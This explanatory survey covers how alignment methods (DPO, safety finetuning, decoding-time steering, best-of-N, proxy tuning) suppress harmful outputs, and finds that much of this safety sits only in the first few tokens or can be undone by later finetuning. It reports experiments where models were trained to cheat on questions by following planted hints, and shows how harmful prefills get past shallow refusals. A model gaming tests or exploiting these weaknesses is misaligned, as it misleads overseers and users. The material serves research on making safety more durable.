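*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares the internals of GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. Each layer of the model can add many fixed vectors to the hidden state, in amounts that depend on the text so far, and some of these vectors make swear words more likely. DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the average toxicity score on very difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors barely changed. Instead, small changes across many layers shifted the hidden state so that the model used those vectors less. Lee and colleagues then brought the score back to 0.458 with a small edit to the weights and no retraining.

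Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this account incomplete. They tested GPT-2 Medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each base model, they set the 256 units most associated with toxicity to their average activity after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all units of this type in the model. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the others increased it.

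Yang and colleagues also edited the units' activity during generation, without changing any weights. With suitable settings, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the text overlapped less with real Wikipedia text. Control during generation can therefore reproduce much of DPO's effect. The two papers disagree about which units matter, but both found that DPO hardly changes the weights that produce toxic text. In these models, at least, DPO made toxic text less likely without removing the ability to write it.

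#### Safety in the first few tokens

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive parts, each given what came before, so training can make a harmful answer rare by shrinking a single factor. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.1 and then continues it with probability 0.9. Cutting the first probability to 0.001 reduces the total from 0.09 to 0.0009. But if the model does begin the harmful answer, it still continues it 90% of the time.

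In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in chat models from Meta and Google. Across a set of harmful answers, the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The base models also gave far fewer harmful answers when their answers had to begin with a refusal. The base model Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

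Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training does little to teach a model more than how to begin an answer. People don't write example answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what the model would write after one.

The exact next-token rule doesn't have this gap, because ψ applies after any opening, including one the model would rarely write. Steering during generation can still correct an answer after a bad start if the estimate of ψ is accurate for such openings. An estimate learned from ordinary samples may be inaccurate there, because those samples contain few bad openings.

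*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the concentration on early tokens to the gradient. When a model trains on a refusal, the push on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Once the refusal has begun, the base model already expects the rest, so p is high and the push is weak. The proof assumes that p gets close to 1, but the paper describes values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so this mechanism probably explains only part of the pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning and DPO all concentrate the training signal on early tokens.

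Finetuning can change how a model continues a harmful answer if the training data include answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, and in about half of the training examples the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When the model was given answers that already contained 40 harmful tokens, the share it continued harmfully fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

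Two recent papers respond to this finding in opposite ways. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports that its divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers to safety questions but low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the change early but moves it from the refusal phrase to an explicit assessment that the model writes before replying. A lasting divergence shows that training changed the later predictions, but only testing the answers can show whether they are safer.

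Deeper training may not erase the old behaviour. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, November 2026) reported that finetuned models can still process the internal states of the models they came from, and tend to return to the old behaviour when given those states.

### How long the protection lasts

Finetuning stores protection in the model's weights, so later training can weaken it, even if the training data are harmless. The extent of the damage evidently depends on both the model and the data. When Qi and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on summaries of conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training on school mathematics raised the rate only to 3.3%, and Google's Gemma hardly changed in either case.

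Their remedy restrains the first five tokens of each answer during later training. The gradient for each token gets the weight

2 × sigmoid( b × log( p_old / p_new ) )

where p_old is the token's probability under the safety-trained model, p_new is its present probability, and b sets the strength of the restraint. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more likely than it used to be. Qi and colleagues set b to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for later ones. If a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.02 with b = 2 and 0.89 with b = 0.1. With this restraint, training on the summaries left the harmful rate at 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. The method helps only if the person doing the later training chooses to use it.

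He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared ways of removing a bad habit. They first trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, and then trained them to stop. Their own method, PEARL, is a version of GRPO in which the model often has to continue from partway through a cheating answer, and earns a reward for recovering. The table shows how often a hint turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one:

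| Training against cheating | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Supervised training on honest answers | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gradient ascent on cheating answers | 44.7% | 0.6% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 74.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The 0.6% for gradient ascent is misleading because that model also answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. It had stopped cheating mostly because it no longer gave useful answers.

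He et al. then trained the repaired models further, either on the data that had caused the bad behaviour or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. In most settings, the behaviour came back least after PEARL. One exception was the cheating version of Qwen3-4B, where supervised training held up better under heavy retraining on cheating. PEARL draws its bad openings from a collection made once, before training, so unlike RePULSe's samples, they don't change as the model's weaknesses change.

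*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes a theory of why models drift back to how they behaved before safety training. According to the theory, the original training data influence the model much more than the safety data because there are far more of them. The theory also predicts that models with more safety training revert faster when later training conflicts with it.

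However, later finetuning, like the original safety training, can hide an earlier change without erasing it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finetuned a model on positive film reviews, then trained it in the opposite direction until its behaviour score returned to the starting level. In the run with the longest initial training, the average log-probability per token of those reviews was still −2.874 after this reversal, compared with −3.000 for the base model. Over 100 tokens, that difference makes a typical review about 300,000 times as likely as under the base model.

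### Combining the two

#### Finetuning first, then rejecting

Finetuning alone can't enforce a hard ban, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Kim and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, there are target distributions with a hard ban that no practical token-by-token model can match. Their method, GUARD, finetunes a model toward the target and then rejects any output that still violates the ban.

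Let A be the share of the finetuned model's texts that pass, and q the distribution after rejection. For every acceptable text, q(s) = pθ(s)/A. Substituting this into the divergence gives

D(σ‖pθ) = D(σ‖q) − log A

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that reduces the left side limits both the distortion that remains after rejection and the number of draws per accepted text.

In one test, every text had to contain the word "amazing". The base model needed about 435 samples per accepted text, and the finetuned model needed 2.4. Training took another 800,000 samples, so counting only the sampling, finetuning uses fewer samples overall after about 1,850 accepted texts. Asking for the word in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate, but it made the texts less varied and concentrated the word in their first few positions. Kim and colleagues therefore used the prompt only to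 start the training.

The saving is large because the base model almost always failed. If 99% of its texts already pass, finetuning can save almost nothing. When failures are rare, finetuning would be worth adding to prevent the bad texts that the filter misses, and that requires a different test from the filter's. If 1% of texts are bad and the test misses a tenth of them, the filter alone leaves about 0.1% bad texts. Finetuning that makes the detectable bad texts 100 times rarer, but doesn't affect the others, leaves 0.109%. Filtering the finetuned model's output with the same test leaves about 0.1%, no better than the filter alone.

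#### Imitating best-of-N

A developer can also finetune a model to write what best-of-N would have picked, so that each answer takes one draw instead of N. Since best-of-N multiplies a text's base probability by N × u^(N−1), where u is the text's rank from 0 to 1, minimizing the divergence from pθ to the best-of-N distribution is the same as maximizing

E[ (N − 1) × log u(s) ] − D(pθ‖p0)

This is penalized reinforcement learning with log u as the reward and β = N − 1. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) trains models toward this target. The reward falls most steeply at the bottom of the ranking. With N = 4, the target halves the probability of a median text but makes one at the first percentile 250,000 times less likely. That suits a developer who wants to avoid the worst answers. However, the finetuned model learns to exploit the scorer's errors, as best-of-N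 does, and the developer cannot lower N after training.

#### Borrowing a small model's finetuning

Proxy tuning, from *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), finetunes a small model and adds the change in its logits to those of a large one:

softmax( z_large + z_small,tuned − z_small,base )

This is the DExperts formula with α = 1, where the tuned small model is the expert and the untuned one is the anti-expert. Suppose finetuning cuts the small model's probability for "idiot" from 0.40 to 0.04 and raises all other tokens in proportion. If the large model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.50, the formula lowers its weight to 0.05 and raises the combined weight of the other tokens to 0.80. After normalization, "idiot" has a probability of 5.9%.

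If the small model has reached its own target, the ratio of its tuned to its untuned probabilities is ψ(x, v)/ψ(x). Proxy tuning then steers the large model with the small model's lookahead function. The steering is wrong where the two models would finish the same opening differently. As with DExperts, the developer doesn't need the large model's weights, but the models must share a vocabulary. Two proxies, each a tenth of the large model's size, add roughly 20% to the computation. A copy of the large model's weights doesn't include the protection.

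#### Training with later selection in mind

Some decoding-time defences rely on a model's existing safety training. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes one that guards only the first two tokens and another that guards only the first five. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into a partly written answer. The hidden states at those tokens separate harmful from harmless text much better than the hidden states at the answer's own tokens.

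Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, instead train the model to suit the selection that will later be applied to its answers. In their simplest example, an answer is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − y² and another's is 1 − (1 − y)². Ordinary training on the average reward produces a model that always answers 0.5, which earns 0.75 from each user. If each user will instead receive whichever of two answers scores higher on their own reward, the best model spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1. Its average reward is 0.83 with this selection and 0.67 without it.

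Takakura and colleagues found the same pattern when they finetuned Alpaca-7B, a chat model, for best-of-4 selection by either helpfulness or harmlessness. The finetuned model offered better trade-offs between the two than an ordinarily trained model, but only with selection. Anyone who copies such a model's weights and skips the selection may therefore get a less safe model than an ordinarily trained one.
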